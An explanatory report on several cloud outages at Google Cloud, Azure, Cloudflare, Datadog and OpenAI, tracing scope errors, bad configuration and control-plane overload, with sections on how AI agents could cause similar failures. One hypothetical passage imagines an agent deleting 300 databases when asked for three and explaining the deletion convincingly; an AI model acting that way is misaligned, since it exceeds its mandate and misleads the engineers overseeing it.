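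At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Within seconds, every region had a copy. Service Control read the policy, ran the new check and crashed. Each time the program restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again. Spare copies of the program in other regions didn't help because they read the same policy, which made this a common-cause failure.

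Google didn't specify in its full report whether a person or a program made the policy change, or why the fields were blank. BTW Media (2025) reports an early finding that the trigger was an "invalid automated quota update". After the outage Google froze "manual policy pushes", so people could evidently make such changes too.

### The disable switch and the restart surge

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new code included a switch, which Google calls a red button, to turn off that part of the policy check. The switch was ready to release about 25 minutes after the outage started and was in place everywhere within 40. This was a quick response, but the bad policy had spread just as widely within seconds.

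Smaller regions recovered first. In some of the larger ones, including us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database holding the policies. Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, a rule that makes a program wait longer after each failed attempt and adds a random delay so that copies don't all try again together. For example, if 1,000 copies spread their reads at random over a minute instead of all reading in the same second, the database handles about 17 requests a second instead of 1,000.

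Engineers limited how quickly copies could restart and sent some traffic to other databases. Recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The surge resembled the one in EC2's lease system later that year.

Some Google products took longer to recover than Service Control did. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) records an incident lasting 7 hours and 27 minutes. BTW Media counts more than 50 affected services and says most regions recovered within two hours. Ventrata's web checkouts and payments were failing an hour after the policy change, and its services were fully back three hours later.

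Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the system that publishes those notices. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it too. The outage also affected Vertex AI, Google's platform for running AI models.

### What Google promised to change

Google froze changes to Service Control after it recovered, then announced several longer repairs:

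- send globally copied data out in steps, with enough time between them to find faults
- put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default
- split Service Control into parts that "fail open", so that requests still go through when one check breaks
- add better error handling and randomised backoff
- keep monitoring and status notices working when Google Cloud is down

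The step-by-step copying addresses this outage most directly. If the policy had gone to one region first, Service Control would have crashed there and engineers could have stopped the copying. However, regions would briefly have different policies, which is tolerable for most quota changes but could be a problem for an urgent one, such as a limit meant to stop an attacker who is running up a customer's bill.

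The risk of failing open also depends on the type of check. If Google lets requests through when a quota check breaks, some customers may exceed their limits for an hour, but if it does so when an identity check breaks, strangers may gain access. Google doesn't specify in its report which checks would fail open or when the repairs would be complete, and it doesn't seem to have published an update on them.

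### How Azure Front Door distributes customer settings

Azure Front Door has servers at more than 210 edge sites, which are close to users. When someone opens a shop's website, a nearby edge site applies the shop's security rules and passes the request to the shop's own servers. Microsoft also uses Front Door for its own services, including the Azure Portal, where customers manage their cloud resources.

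*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), written by three people who work on Azure networking, is the fullest first-hand account of the October outages. They explain that the control plane translates a customer's change, such as a new routing rule, into metadata that the edge servers can use. Every edge site holds settings for hundreds of thousands of customers, so if one customer's change crashes a server, it affects every customer who uses that server.

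To guard against this, Microsoft's ConfigShield system sends each change to a few test sites, then to a small group of live "canary" sites, and then to the rest in growing waves. A change moves on only if errors and delays stay low. Once the change has reached every site, the system saves the resulting configuration as the last known good one for automatic rollbacks.

Rollout time depends on the kind of change. Microsoft releases new Front Door software over two to three weeks. Shared security data, such as lists of suspicious addresses, goes out daily with waits of more than 12 hours. Customers' settings normally went worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes, which Tiwari and colleagues describe as the industry norm. Speed matters here because an online shop under attack needs its new blocking rule to work right away. But both October outages came from the route used for customers' settings, which left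 the least time to notice a fault.

### 9 October: a clean-up that bypassed the protection

In early October, Microsoft was moving some customers to a new version of Front Door's control plane while the old one kept running. On 7 October, one customer's sequence of operations triggered a defect in the new version, causing it to produce metadata that the edge servers couldn't process. ConfigShield blocked the metadata, and Microsoft then stopped sending requests to the new version, according to its preliminary review, which Boltrics (2025) reposted for its own customers.

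The fault had not yet harmed customers, but the bad metadata remained in the system. Two days later, engineers began to remove it by hand, in a way that bypassed ConfigShield. The metadata spread beyond the canary sites and crashed the program that loads settings on each edge server.

The clean-up began at 07:30 UTC and affected customers 20 minutes later, according to a copy of Microsoft's timeline in *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025). Monitoring detected the loss of servers at 08:13. At the peak, about 17% of requests failed in Africa and 6% in Europe. Front Door sent traffic to the healthy sites, and the extra load slowed them down. Availability returned to normal at 12:50 and response times at 16:00.

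The timeline attributes the crashes to a "previously identified" bug in the data plane. If Microsoft had found the bug before the clean-up, the engineers may have had enough information to know the clean-up was dangerous. But the phrase could also just mean that the bug was found earlier that morning.

The repair led to another outage the same evening. Engineers had routed the Azure Portal around Front Door to get it working. At 19:39 they moved its traffic back, and within four minutes the portal was failing again. A separate *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025) shows that they did not confirm the move as the cause until 20:30.

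### 29 October: settings that passed every check

Early accounts of the larger outage were misleading about the validation checks. ganesansenthilvel (2025) wrote in a blog post the next day that a software defect let the change skip validation. Tiwari and colleagues wrote in December that the checks ran and the settings passed them. Their account is better evidence because they are in charge of the system and explain how a bad setting could pass.

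The sequence was as follows:

1. Customers made changes to their settings. The changes themselves were valid, according to the summary of Microsoft's findings in Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025).
2. Two versions of the control plane processed different changes in the sequence, and together they produced metadata that was incompatible with the edge servers' software.
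3. At each stage of the rollout, the servers loaded the new settings, began using them and reported that all was well. ConfigShield moved on to the next stage.
4. When the rollout had reached every site, the system saved the new settings as the last known good configuration.
5. The servers then cleared old settings from memory. A defect in this step crashed the master process, which manages all the others on a server.

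The servers did step 5 asynchronously, in the background after they had already reported success. The health checks tested whether a server could load the settings and serve traffic with them, which it could at that point. Microsoft traces the crash to reference counting, in which a program tracks how many of its parts still use a piece of memory and frees it when the count reaches zero. A wrong count can make a program free memory that is still in use.

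Microsoft had fixed a different defect after 9 October. The crash on the 9th happened while the servers were loading the metadata, so an ordinary rollout would probably have caught it at an early stage.

### A worldwide failure and a slow restart

The outage lasted 8 hours and 24 minutes, from 15:41 UTC to 00:05 UTC the next day, and affected every application that used Front Door. The Stack reports that Microsoft marked every Azure region as critical and that at least 20 Azure services had problems. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* lists an airline, an airport and a telecommunications company among the affected customers.

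ThousandEyes (2025), measuring from outside, observed Front Door servers in scattered places around the world refusing connections immediately. Overloaded servers usually slow down first, so this pattern suggested a configuration fault on the servers. Customers gained little from having their own servers in several regions, because users reached every region through Front Door. As Front Door servers dropped out, traffic was spread unevenly across the rest, which caused problems even in partly healthy regions.

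Engineers moved the Azure Portal off Front Door at 17:26, blocked all new customer settings at 17:30 and began deploying a last known good configuration at 17:40, according to InfoQ (2025). By then the outage had lasted two hours. The most recent saved version already contained the bad metadata, so restoring it unchanged would have brought the fault back.

Tiwari and colleagues don't explain how engineers got a clean version. The only description seems to be in a personal blog post by mohitmishra786, *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*. According to the post, engineers removed the bad entries from the saved copy by hand because returning to an older one was riskier. The post gets the year of the outage wrong, so this detail needs better confirmation. Microsoft has since added a tool that returns to any earlier saved version with one click.

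The servers then took about four and a half hours to reload. *Azure Front Door* by Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), a follow-up to the December post, explains why. The worker processes that handle customer traffic normally recover from a crash in under a second. If the master process crashes, the server takes about an hour to restart from a local store of translated settings. On 29 October, a defect in the recovery process marked that store as unusable, so each server had to translate the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again, although most of those settings had nothing wrong with them.

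Microsoft kept customers from changing their Front Door settings until 5 November while it added safeguards. For about a week, customers' websites were running, but neither their owners nor an AI agent could have added an urgent security rule through Front Door.

A stored configuration can still be a good safeguard if the fault hasn't reached it. During an outage of Azure's network gateways on 30 September 2026, some gateways that had received no new settings for about 30 minutes restored their connections from stored copies, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026).

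### Which of Microsoft's repairs are finished

The table gives the position in March 2026, when Tiwari and colleagues published their follow-up.

| Repair | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clean-ups must go through the same stages and checks as other changes | Completed |
| Servers finish all processing of new settings before they report success | Completed |
| More stages, with longer waits between them | Completed |
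| Worker processes keep serving traffic if the master process crashes | Completed |
| A separate process on every server tries new settings first | Completed |
| Critical Microsoft services get a separate backup for Front Door | First group completed, automation due in March 2026 |
| Servers recover within about 10 minutes | Due in April 2026 |
| One customer's settings can't affect another customer | Due in June 2026 |

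The process that tries settings first, called Food Taster, loads each new configuration in isolation. The servers that carry traffic receive the configuration only if it loads successfully. In a January 2026 drill, engineers gave Food Taster deliberately faulty settings. It crashed as intended, the system stopped the update within about five seconds, and no customer traffic was affected.

The drill is good evidence that Food Taster catches settings that fail when it processes them. But Food Taster handles no customer traffic, so it could miss a fault that appears only with an unusual request or under heavy load, like the one behind Microsoft's November 2026 email outage.

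With the additional waits, customers' changes took about 45 minutes instead of 5 to 10. By March they took 20, and Microsoft was aiming for 15. A shorter wait is reasonable now that servers finish their processing before reporting success, but it leaves less time for other kinds of faults to appear.

Separating customers from one another would do the most to limit the damage from an unknown fault, because it doesn't depend on detecting the fault. Microsoft doesn't seem to have publicly confirmed that it met the June deadline for this work. It advises customers with critical systems to have another route to their servers in case Front Door becomes unavailable.

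### Why the staged rollouts didn't contain the faults

| | Google Cloud, 12 June | Front Door, 9 October | Front Door, 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went through stages | The code, but not the policy | The settings, until the clean-up | The settings |
| How the bad data spread | Automatic copying to all regions | A manual operation that bypassed the checks | The normal rollout |
| When the crash came | When the policy reached code released two weeks earlier | When servers loaded the data | After the rollout had finished |
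| Reach | Every region | Mainly Europe and Africa | Worldwide |

A staged rollout contains a fault only if the fault appears before the change moves on. Suppose a rollout has five stages and waits two minutes at each, so it takes ten minutes. If servers crash 12 minutes after loading the change, the first crash comes two minutes after the rollout has finished. With nine minutes at each stage, the first crash would come during the second stage, in time to keep the change from the last three. These delays are made up, since Microsoft hasn't published the exact timing of the crashes, but they show why a longer rollout could have helped on 29 October.

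Longer waits wouldn't have helped with Google's code, because it was harmless until a certain kind of policy arrived. That took two weeks, but it could have taken a year. Google could have found the fault only by creating such a policy on purpose, preferably in one region cut off from the global copying.

### How the same faults could arise with agents

Telling an agent to release Google's new code region by region would not have prevented the outage. The missing error handling was visible in the code, so a careful reviewer might have caught it in May. A reviewer of the June policy would have seen blank fields but no sign that they could crash a program. If different agents handle the code and the policy, neither may see both the missing error handling and the blank fields that trigger the crash.

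Permissions can be misleading in the same way. An agent with permission to write to only one table in one region can cause a worldwide outage with a single entry if the provider copies that table everywhere. Whoever grants the permission needs to know where the data is copied.

Routine clean-up is also an attractive job to give an agent, because it is tedious and seems low-risk. The clean-up of 9 October was manual, but an agent with the same permission to bypass ConfigShield could have released the same metadata. Microsoft's rule that clean-ups must go through the normal stages would protect against this mistake whether a person or an agent made it.

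An agent monitoring the rollout on 29 October would have seen every check pass and reported success. If it had then restored the latest saved configuration in response to the crashes, it would have reinstalled the fault.

The customers whose changes set off the 29 October outage hadn't made a mistake, so more accurate agents on the customer side wouldn't have prevented it. As with the DynamoDB plans, agents could make such an outage more likely by changing settings more often or in sequences that people rarely use.

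A mistake in customers' own files can also go unnoticed until a later change triggers it. Suppose agents at five hundred companies set their databases to skip the final snapshot. A company that tries the setting on a few databases first will see no problem. Months later, one company makes a change that replaces its orders database and loses the orders. The other 499 have the same setting and don't know it matters. They could find out safely by replacing a test copy of the database and checking whether they can recover the data.

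## Two 2026 outages in which a change reached too many targets

A change that is harmless on one device can cause an outage if software applies it to a whole data centre. In July 2026, Microsoft set out to repair one optical device in its West US region, but its automation cut off all the optical devices linking a data centre to the outside. In February, a clean-up job at Cloudflare that was meant to delete only the internet addresses customers had given up began deleting all the addresses in the service.

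These were errors of scope, in which the action is valid but the list of targets is wrong. In the Google Cloud and Azure Front Door outages, by contrast, the data itself made servers crash.

### Azure West US, 23 July 2026

Optical devices send data as light through the fibre cables that connect a data centre to Microsoft's wide-area network, which links its data centres to each other and to the internet. Before a repair, automation withdraws the device's routes, the announcements that tell other equipment which addresses it can reach, so that traffic moves to another path. This data centre had two redundant paths, so repairing one device should not have affected customers.

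Microsoft's later review of the outage, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), traces the error to a defect in a "blast radius analysis system", which helps determine what equipment a repair covers. The defect expanded the repair from one device to all the optical devices on the data centre's outside links.

A safety check then had to confirm that at least one of the two paths would stay available. It passed because it tested each device separately. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each path has four devices. Taking any one device out of service leaves the other path working, so each of the eight passes the check, but taking out all eight together leaves neither path working.

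Testing the whole list together would have revealed the problem. Microsoft says it never designed the check to handle all of a data centre's devices in one request.

### Three hours to find the cause

The routes disappeared at 14:44 UTC, and traffic could no longer enter or leave the region normally. Traffic within West US was unaffected. The table uses Microsoft's preliminary timeline, as Barua reports in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (2026).

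| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:44 | Maintenance starts and customers may begin to lose connections |
| 14:45 | Engineers review traffic, routing and recent changes |
| 15:00–16:00 | They establish the extent of the outage and investigate unstable routes across the wide-area network |
| 16:00–17:45 | They narrow the search to faulty route announcements and link these to recent fibre maintenance |
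| 17:45 | They start to reverse the maintenance change |
| 18:26 | The reversal is complete and the network works again |
| 19:41 | All affected Azure services have recovered |

Of the 4 hours and 57 minutes, about three hours went on finding the cause, 41 minutes on reversing the change and 75 minutes on recovering the remaining services.

The evidence misled engineers. The physical links still worked, and neighbouring routers still had healthy connections to each other. Other companies' networks couldn't reach Azure in the region, which looked like a routing fault on the wide-area network rather than a data centre that had lost its links.

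Engineers stopped all physical work in the region but still couldn't connect the outage to the repair. Microsoft says this was because the preparation for the repair "did not succeed", so the physical equipment and its traffic appeared healthy. Surfing Complexity's best guess is that the repair was missing from the log of recent changes because it never finished. If so, engineers had no record of the preparation that caused the outage.

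The flyingpenguin blog post *Bad Brains*, written from the preliminary review, criticises Microsoft for taking three hours to match a change made at 14:44 with routes that disappeared at 14:44. The later review partly answers this criticism, since engineers may not have had a usable record of the change. But a company can prevent that problem by logging each change when it starts, whether or not it finishes.

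Microsoft also had an automated recovery system, which detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them. The system needed the same data centre connection that the change had broken, so every attempt failed. Microsoft doesn't seem to have explained how the engineers' own rollback reached the devices.

### How Microsoft's account changed

According to the preliminary review, quoted in Petri's news article *Microsoft*, "a bug in the request conversion system incorrectly marked additional devices". That system turns a maintenance request into instructions that other software can read. The later review attributed the error to the blast radius analysis system instead.

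The two names may describe the same software or two parts of one process, or Microsoft may have corrected its first finding. In both versions, the list of devices grew after someone made the request. The description of the work also changed, from routine maintenance to a repair to address a reliability risk.

The later review also answered flyingpenguin's question about whether the safety check examined the original request or the expanded one. The check received the expanded list and still approved it, so running it again on the final list would not have solved the problem. Microsoft had to change what the check tested.

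### The effect outside Azure

Barua's company, IncidentHub, monitors the status pages of online services. It found 19 outside services that reported problems linked to the outage, and 16 of them still had open incidents after Azure recovered at 19:41. The count of 19 is probably too low, because some services don't name the supplier that failed. The 16 open incidents may make the recovery look slower than it was, since engineers often keep an incident open while they confirm that a repair has worked.

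MongoDB warned in *Cluster connectivity issues in Azure westus* (2026) that some database servers could appear to be down and that changes to clusters could be delayed. A group of student finance products from Ellucian, which makes software for colleges, went offline. Octopus Deploy, which makes tools for releasing software, listed its blog among the affected services. Microsoft reported in *Azure outage affecting Windows Updates and related services* (2026) that the outage also disrupted Windows Update and the Microsoft Store.

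The fault stayed in one region, unlike in the Front Door outages, so having a second region helped. Alkira's *Networking issues impacting Azure Services in West US* (2026) says active redundancy kept the company's networking service running.

The outage affected Azure's monitoring and security tools, among other products. According to flyingpenguin, this left Microsoft and its customers without the tools they needed to diagnose the outage. That is a reasonable concern for customers who monitored their systems only through Azure, but Microsoft's timeline shows that its own engineers were using measurements from the network within about an hour.

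### Cloudflare, 20 February 2026

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that speeds up and protects other companies' websites. Some customers bring their own internet addresses, in blocks called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. If it withdraws an announcement, users' connections have no route to the addresses and eventually time out.

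When a customer wanted to take a prefix out of the service, Cloudflare staff used to remove it by hand. The company regarded such manual work as risky and wrote a job to do it automatically. Tuber and Trumic explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (2026), the company's own report, that the job regularly asked a central system, the Addressing API, which prefixes were waiting for deletion. It sent this request:

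```
/v1/prefixes?pending_delete
```

The server returned only the prefixes awaiting deletion if "pending_delete" had a value, such as "true". The job sent "pending_delete" without a value, so the server treated the request as one for every prefix. According to the code Cloudflare published, any value, even "false", would have produced the right list.

The job then treated every prefix in the reply as one to delete. It also began deleting the prefixes' service bindings, the records that connect a prefix to the Cloudflare products the customer uses with it.

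Neither program crashed or returned an error. The server sent a valid list in response to a request it could interpret, and the job had permission to delete prefixes because deleting them was its purpose. Narrower permissions would have helped only if they had limited which prefixes the job could delete, or how many.

The faulty code entered Cloudflare's software on 5 February and first ran 15 days later. Reviewers and testers had focused on the steps a customer would follow to manage a prefix, and these worked. They had not tested what would happen when the job changed customers' data by itself, and the made-up data in the test environment didn't expose the mistake.

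### Fifty minutes of deletions

The job started at 17:56 UTC. Changes to the Addressing API reached Cloudflare's whole network immediately, without a staged rollout, but the job worked through the list gradually. An engineer stopped it at 18:46, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes, roughly a quarter. At that rate, about 22 a minute, it would have withdrawn all of them in around three and a quarter hours.

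Cloudflare's engineers became involved at 18:13 because of failures on the website for 1.1.1.1, the company's public DNS service. The DNS service kept working. The engineers needed another 33 minutes to find and stop the job.

Stopping the job didn't restore what it had already deleted. The prefixes were in three different states, which needed different repairs.

| What the job had removed | How service came back |
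|---|---|
| Only the announcement | Customers could switch it back on in Cloudflare's dashboard |
| The announcement and some service bindings | Customers could restore some of their prefixes, but not all |
| The announcement and every service binding | Cloudflare had to send the bindings to every machine at the edge of its network again |

At 19:19, Cloudflare began telling customers how to restore their own prefixes. It restored around 800 itself at about 20:20 and finished restoring the remaining 300 or so at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic put the outage at 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is 5 hours and 7 minutes.

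The dashboard did not work for Laravel, whose hosting service had lost its connections (Laravel, 2026). Laravel tried to switch its prefixes back on at about 19:40 and found them locked as "Withdrawn". It told Cloudflare, which acknowledged the problem at 20:50 and restored the service at 21:57. Laravel's outage lasted about 3 hours and 15 minutes.

Recovery was also slow because Cloudflare kept customers' chosen settings in the same database it used to operate the network. When the job deleted records there, engineers had no separate copy of the intended configuration to apply and had to work from database snapshots.

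Cloudflare planned to take regular snapshots of the settings and release each one gradually, so it could quickly return to the last known good configuration. It also planned a circuit breaker to automatically stop changes that spread too fast or too widely, such as a sudden rise in withdrawals. Cloudflare later announced on its *post mortem* page that it had completed its wider resilience programme, including new tools for safer configuration changes, but the announcement doesn't mention the circuit breaker.

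The faulty job was part of that programme, which Cloudflare calls "Code Orange: Fail Small". Automating the job eliminated the risk of a typing mistake, but an engineer removing prefixes by hand would probably have questioned a list of more than 4,000.

### A security fix on the wrong storage accounts

Another scope error at Microsoft that month more closely resembles one an agent could make while working through the findings of a security scan. On 2 February, according to Microsoft's review, an automated process began turning off anonymous access to storage accounts that Microsoft manages. Anonymous access lets anyone read files without signing in, so turning it off is usually sensible.

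However, some of those accounts held small programs that new virtual servers download during setup, and Microsoft had left those accounts open on purpose. Faulty data in the process that chose the targets put them on the list. Once they were closed, customers in many regions had trouble creating or resizing servers. The failures also affected GitHub's Copilot coding agent and its AI code reviewer, which run on the same infrastructure.

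The process went region by region at first, but a defect in its health assessment let the wrong list spread quickly across many regions. Microsoft says the process followed its safe deployment practices, but it also promised to bring the process "more in line" with them.

The main problem lasted about six and a half hours. As engineers reopened the accounts, work that had been waiting resumed all at once and overloaded an identity service in two regions. The overload caused further failures until 06:05 the next morning.

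A limit on the number of changes might not have stopped this process, because closing many accounts was its normal work. Catching the error would have required checking the closures against the accounts Microsoft had deliberately left open.

### Whether AI was involved

No published account links the West US or Cloudflare outage to an AI model. The full title of flyingpenguin's post calls the Azure outage a "Microsoft AI Demonstration", but the post says AI appears in Microsoft's marketing and not in its description of the incident. Earlier that month, Microsoft had promoted an AI system called Brain as a way to make deployments safer and detect outages, but its reviews of the outage don't say whether Brain played any part.

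Cloudflare published the faulty code but did not say who wrote it or whether they used an AI tool. The query is short, and either a person or a model could easily have written it. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. The companies could have left a minor role for AI out of their accounts, but there is no evidence that they did.

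### How an agent could get the scope wrong

An agent also turns a person's request into instructions for a machine, so it can make a similar mistake. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete three databases left over from last week's test. The agent writes a command that selects databases by label but leaves the label blank. The tool treats a blank label as "all", so the command covers 300 databases, including the one that holds a shop's orders.

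A check based only on the command can confirm that each database exists and that the agent has permission to delete it, but not that the engineer meant to delete three. That requires the original request, or at least the number and names of the databases the engineer expected to lose. A Terraform plan helps because it shows how many resources Terraform will destroy, but someone still has to compare that number with the request.

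The comparison with agents is limited because the Microsoft and Cloudflare systems were ordinary programs that followed fixed rules. A capable agent might notice that three databases had become 300 and ask the engineer before going on. It might also decide that all 300 looked unused and explain the deletion convincingly. These outages provide no evidence about which is more likely.

Several agents could also recreate the fault in the West US safety check, even if none of them made a scope error. Suppose one agent prepares a repair on path A while another prepares one on path B. Each correctly finds that the other path is working and starts its repair, so the data centre loses both paths. To prevent this, the agents would need a shared record of planned work, and the check would have to take into account repairs that other agents had already reserved.

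Such a record is harder to arrange across companies. If agents at five hundred companies each delete a database, each company's check covers only one deletion, which may look normal. Only the cloud provider can see that hundreds of customers are making the same change at once, and it would still have to distinguish a shared mistake from a sensible response to the same security advice.

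## Three outages in which one change hit many clusters at once

Large outages have come from changes that reached many separate systems at nearly the same time. In March 2023, an automatic operating-system update disconnected more than half the machines of Datadog, a monitoring software company, across three cloud providers. In December 2024, a new monitoring service overloaded the control planes of OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters. In September 2026, a backlog of routine updates to Azure's network gateways overwhelmed control planes in at least 33 regions. None of the three companies lists AI among the causes.

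### Datadog, 8 March 2023

Datadog runs five regions on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, with no direct connections or shared control plane between them. According to Bernaille (2023) in *2023-03-08 incident*, one of several Datadog posts with that title, the company normally releases a change to experimental clusters, then to staging clusters, then to one production cluster in the smallest region, and later to other regions. Engineers wait between a week and a month at each step.

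The change that caused the outage bypassed this process. Datadog's machines run Ubuntu, a version of Linux that by default installs security updates once a day, at a random time between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC. Datadog didn't need these automatic updates, because it regularly replaces its machines with patched ones, but the updates had caused no trouble for years and nobody had turned them off.

On 7 March, Ubuntu published a security patch for systemd, the software that starts and manages other programs on a Linux machine. The next morning it disconnected machines as follows:

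1. A networking tool called Cilium had already added routing rules to each machine, which direct traffic to and from the programs running there. Cilium had also replaced the rule by which a machine accepts traffic addressed to itself with a copy lower in the list.
2. The patch restarted systemd-networkd, the part of systemd that manages network settings.
3. On starting, systemd-networkd deleted every routing rule it had not created, including Cilium's copy. The original rule did not come back.
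4. The machine could still send requests, but when replies arrived it sent them back out instead of accepting them, and the cloud provider's network dropped them.

The machine kept running but was cut off from the network. According to Lê-Quôc (2023), in *2023-03-08 Incident*, tests had missed this because systemd-networkd starts before Cilium adds its rules on a new or rebooted machine, so it has nothing to delete. The fault appears only when something restarts systemd-networkd on a machine already in use.

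Datadog introduced this version of Ubuntu gradually from November 2022, and by March over 90% of its machines ran it. No systemd patch arrived in those four months, so the staged rollout put the fault on nearly every machine without revealing it. Google's region-by-region release did much the same with the untested quota check in Service Control.

Bernaille says Datadog lost more than 60% of its servers, or tens of thousands of machines. *Failure is inevitable*, a later account by de Vesine, Thomas and Kowalewski, gives 50–60% of Datadog's Kubernetes machines. The rest were unaffected because they ran an older version of Ubuntu or had not yet downloaded the patch. But customers lost far more than 60% of the service. To avoid false alarms, Datadog's software held back results until their data was complete, so for many products the pages loaded but were empty.

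This is the clearest common-cause failure among the outages covered here, because no region relied on another. In a follow-up also titled *2023-03-08 incident* (2023), Bernaille concludes that separate regions on separate clouds were not enough when all the machines ran the same operating system, container software and version of Kubernetes-style orchestration. A sixth region with the same setup would probably have failed too. Similarly, in the beta-factor model, extra copies barely help against a shared fault.

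The regions also updated within the same hour. If Ubuntu had spread its updates over a week instead, about 0.4% of Datadog's machines would have gone offline in the first hour, assuming the same total loss. Engineers might have needed longer to notice such a small loss, but they would have had days to prevent the rest.

The update had run everywhere by 07:00, less than an hour after monitoring detected a problem at 06:03. According to de Vesine's *2023-03-08 incident* (2023), the engineers on duty didn't know of any channel that could update all of Datadog at once, so they had to set aside their assumptions about the system. They identified the automatic updates as the trigger at 11:36. The separation between regions also slowed the repair, because they had to fix each region individually.

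### The same fault on different clouds

Google Cloud and Azure left the disconnected machines running. Once Datadog's engineers worked out that restarting a machine would reconnect it, they could recover the machines with their data intact.

AWS detected that the machines had failed their network checks, terminated them and launched replacements. By 08:00 it had replaced about 60% of the machines in Datadog's AWS region. Web services there recovered quickly, so engineers at first thought AWS was in better shape than the other clouds. But many of Datadog's databases kept their data on disks inside the machines, and AWS had deleted those disks when it terminated the machines. Datadog had to restore the data from backups or process it again, and permanently lost a small amount.

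An agent that follows the sensible rule "replace any machine that fails its health check" would have made the same mistake on all three clouds.

The replacement machines then had to queue for network interfaces, which Cilium requested from AWS. In three of the largest clusters, a bug bypassed Cilium's limit on request frequency, and Cilium sent up to 8,000 requests a minute from each cluster. AWS refused more than 99% of them between 06:00 and 15:00. Meanwhile, Datadog's automatic scaling detected work waiting for machines and added more machines, which also needed interfaces. Engineers turned off the scaling, deleted thousands of unfinished machines and persuaded AWS to raise its own limit.

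Recovery also needed more capacity than normal operation, because Datadog had hours of stored data to process. As it added machines in its European region, it reached a Google Cloud limit of 15,500 machines in one group of connected networks and could not add more for almost four hours. Datadog declared all its services working at 08:58 on 9 March, about 27 hours after the outage began.

### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

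OpenAI's outage began with a release meant to improve reliability. The company runs hundreds of Kubernetes clusters, and its engineers wanted more detailed measurements of the clusters' control planes. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes how the service released to collect these measurements disrupted ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the company's API.

The new service's configuration made every machine in a cluster send expensive requests to the cluster's API servers. The cost of each request grew with the size of the cluster. A larger cluster therefore had more machines sending requests, and each request took more work. If the cost of a request is proportional to the number of machines, n, then

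total load ∝ n × n = n²

Suppose a test cluster has 50 machines and a production cluster has 5,000. The production cluster sends 100 times as many requests, and each takes 100 times as much work to process, so the load is 10,000 times as high. These sizes are made up because OpenAI says only that its large clusters have thousands of machines, and the actual work per request may not have been exactly proportional to cluster size. No ordinary increase in the number of API servers would handle such an increase in load.

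OpenAI had tried the service in a staging cluster the day before and found no problem, because the overload appeared only in clusters above a certain size. Its engineers had also checked how much memory and processor time the service would use on the machines in every cluster, but not how much work it would create for the API servers.

### Stored DNS records and the lockout

Programs already running in a Kubernetes cluster can mostly work without its control plane, but at OpenAI they looked up each other's addresses through DNS, which depended on the control plane's API servers. Each machine kept a copy of recent answers, so when the API servers failed, the programs continued to use the stored addresses until they expired over the next 20 minutes.

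The rollout took 29 minutes to reach every cluster. For much of that time, a cluster could lose its control plane and still serve users normally, and the rollout monitored the health of services, not of clusters.

| Time on 11 December (PST) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 PM | The change starts to reach clusters |
| 3:13 PM | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 PM | Customers notice the first problems, and engineers identify the cause |
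| 3:20 PM | The change has reached every cluster |
| 3:40 PM | The disruption is at its worst |
| 4:36 PM | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 PM | All clusters have recovered |

The worst point came 20 minutes after the rollout ended, which fits the time the stored records took to expire. Once they had expired, machines also sent many more DNS lookups, which added to the load on the control planes. Elsewhere in its account, OpenAI gives 3:12 PM as the time it deployed the service, perhaps because the change reached the larger clusters then.

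Unlike Datadog's engineers, OpenAI's engineers diagnosed their outage almost immediately, but they still needed 80 minutes to recover a single cluster. They had to delete the new service, and the API servers that process deletions were too overloaded to handle the request.

They tried three ways to regain access at once. They reduced the size of clusters to cut the load, blocked network access to the administrative interface to stop further resource-intensive requests, and added capacity to the API servers. Together, these measures gave them enough access to remove the service. In some clusters, many programs then restarted and downloaded what they needed at the same time, which caused further congestion, as also happened during AWS's recovery in October 2025.

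A faster diagnosis by an agent would have saved very little time here. An agent that sent its repair through the API servers would have been locked out in the same way. Companies whose repair agents ran on OpenAI's models could have lost those agents too.

### Azure gateways, 30 September 2026

Azure's network gateways connect customers' own networks to the servers they rent from Microsoft. Microsoft regularly updates the gateways' operating systems, normally a few at a time. It had temporarily blocked these updates for one group of gateways, and when the block expired on 30 September, many updates resumed within a short period.

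Updating a gateway restarts it, and the restarted gateway requests its configuration from a control plane that serves the whole region. An earlier release had made the control plane process these requests more slowly. Microsoft attributes the overload to the combination of more requests and slower processing.

The arithmetic shows how two tolerable changes can be too much together. The number of workers a system needs is the number of requests per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes. In this made-up example, the control plane has ten workers:

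| Situation | Requests per second | Seconds per request | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Slower processing | 40 | 0.15 | 6 |
| Many restarts | 80 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Both | 80 | 0.15 | 12 |

The control plane can handle either change alone, but with both, requests arrive faster than it can finish them and the queue grows. A team that tested the slower release under normal traffic would find no problem, and neither would a team that tested the updates against the older, faster control plane.

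From 20:30 UTC, some management requests to several Azure networking services failed. Existing connections were mostly unaffected, but a faulty health check disconnected some customers of ExpressRoute, which links a company to Azure over a private line.

ExpressRoute gateways have redundant instances so that one can carry traffic while another restarts. The update process was supposed to wait until the restarted instance was ready. But the health check marked that instance healthy before it had received its configuration and routes, and the process moved on to the other instance. The control plane was overloaded, so neither instance could get its routes, and the connection failed. If the check had waited for the routes, the update would have stopped with one instance still working.

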